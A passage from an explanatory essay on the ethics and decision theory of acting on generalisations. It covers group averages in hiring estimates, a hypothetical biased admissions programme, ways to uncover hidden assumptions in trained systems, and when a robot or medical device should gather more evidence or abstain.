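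There is a serious case for using accurate group information. Waters and Honenberger point out that hospitals should give more resources to patients with more risk factors, even if this gives some groups more than others. Johnson cites the philosopher Alex Madva's argument that people need to notice unjust patterns to identify oppression. Obermeyer and colleagues could not have found the fault in the health-care score without comparing Black and white patients. An oximeter that measured skin pigment could use an accurate generalisation about pigment to give dark-skinned patients better readings.

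The conflict is sharpest when group information improves a judgement about one person. Suppose an employer tests applicants for an ability, and a share r of the variation in scores within each group reflects real differences in that ability. The rest is luck on the day. If ability and luck both follow bell curves, the most accurate estimate is

$$\text{estimated ability} = r \times \text{score} + (1-r) \times \text{group average}$$

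Suppose r is 0.8, two groups average 100 and 95, and one applicant from each group scores 110. The estimates are 108 and 107. A defender of the formula can say that, over many applicants, it makes smaller errors than a formula that ignores the group. The second applicant can answer that they lost a point because of how other people scored. If worse schools caused the lower average, the formula also penalizes someone for a disadvantage they have overcome.

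More evidence about each applicant reduces the conflict. If both take a second, equally reliable test and average 110 across the two tests, the gap between the estimates falls from 1 point to about 0.6. An employer who relies on the group average instead of paying for a second test saves money at the second applicant's expense.

Acting on a generalisation can also keep anyone from finding out that it is no longer true. If MatGPT rejects women because few have succeeded, the programme will have few women whose success could correct that generalisation. An insect that turns over above a lamp hits the ground, which exposes the error, but MatGPT would never receive results from the students it rejected.

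An accurate generalisation can therefore still be wrong to use. Antony is right that some of the wrong is moral and would remain even if every belief involved were justified. But Johnson and Munton show that people often defend a generalisation as accurate when they have checked only the average, not the explanation their decision depends on. Banning all such generalisations would be a mistake, because it would also rule out the comparisons that expose unfair treatment.

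### Tests to apply before relying on an assumption

The easiest way to test an assumption is to state it, and this worked well for Polly and Ingenuity. It is harder when nobody wrote the assumption down. Johnson compares some biases to the habits of a chess player who chooses every move consciously but is surprised to hear that they always bring their queen out early. Someone else may have to work out the rule from the player's games, just as someone may have to work out a trained network's assumptions from its behavior.

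Researchers can find a hidden assumption by varying the condition it depends on and keeping everything else the same. They found several of the assumptions in the table this way, by moving a coin, tilting a picture or putting a lamp under a sheet. The method works only for conditions that someone thinks to vary, which is a practical reason to consult the people a mistake would harm.

The remedy also depends on the test's result. Johnson argues that perceptual biases, which follow the frequencies a person encounters, may respond to repeated exposure to counterexamples. She cites evidence that sustained training can reduce the same-race face effect in adults. Essentialist beliefs resist counterexamples because a believer can treat each one as an exception. Explaining how social conditions produce a difference between groups seems to work better against these beliefs. A person may hold the same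 bias in both forms, so removing one can leave the other in place.

A sensor is worth adding if it reduces the robot's average penalty by more than using it adds. Suppose the robot could probe each bright-topped patch with a stick that always distinguishes a bump from a pit. It would then need a detour only for the real pits, for an average penalty of 0.095 × 5, or about 0.5 per patch. If the penalty for a pit is 100, the robot would otherwise go round every patch, at a penalty of 5 each, so the probe saves about 4.5. If the penalty for a pit is 20, the robot would otherwise roll on, at an expected penalty of 1.9, so the probe saves only about 1.4. A probe that adds a penalty of 3 per use is therefore worth having on the dangerous course but not on the safer one.

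Sometimes a system can keep several answers open until it needs to choose. If the robot's routes over and round a patch are the same for the first two metres, it loses nothing by waiting, and on the way it may see a cast shadow that shows which answer is right. The network that produced several surfaces from one picture would suit this approach better than one that returns a single surface. But waiting doesn't help if no new evidence will arrive, and a system that kept every possibility open would be like the learner that can't predict anything.

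The remaining option is to abstain. Waters and Honenberger note that a wrong prediction is hardly better than refusing to predict, and may be worse. A robot that stops and asks an operator is abstaining, and if the operator is always right, the arithmetic is the same as for the probe. An oximeter could show no number when its signal is doubtful, so that a nurse takes a blood sample. But abstaining helps only when someone else can make the decision. The health-care score controlled access to a limited number of places, so a patient without a score would have missed out unless a doctor reviewed the case.
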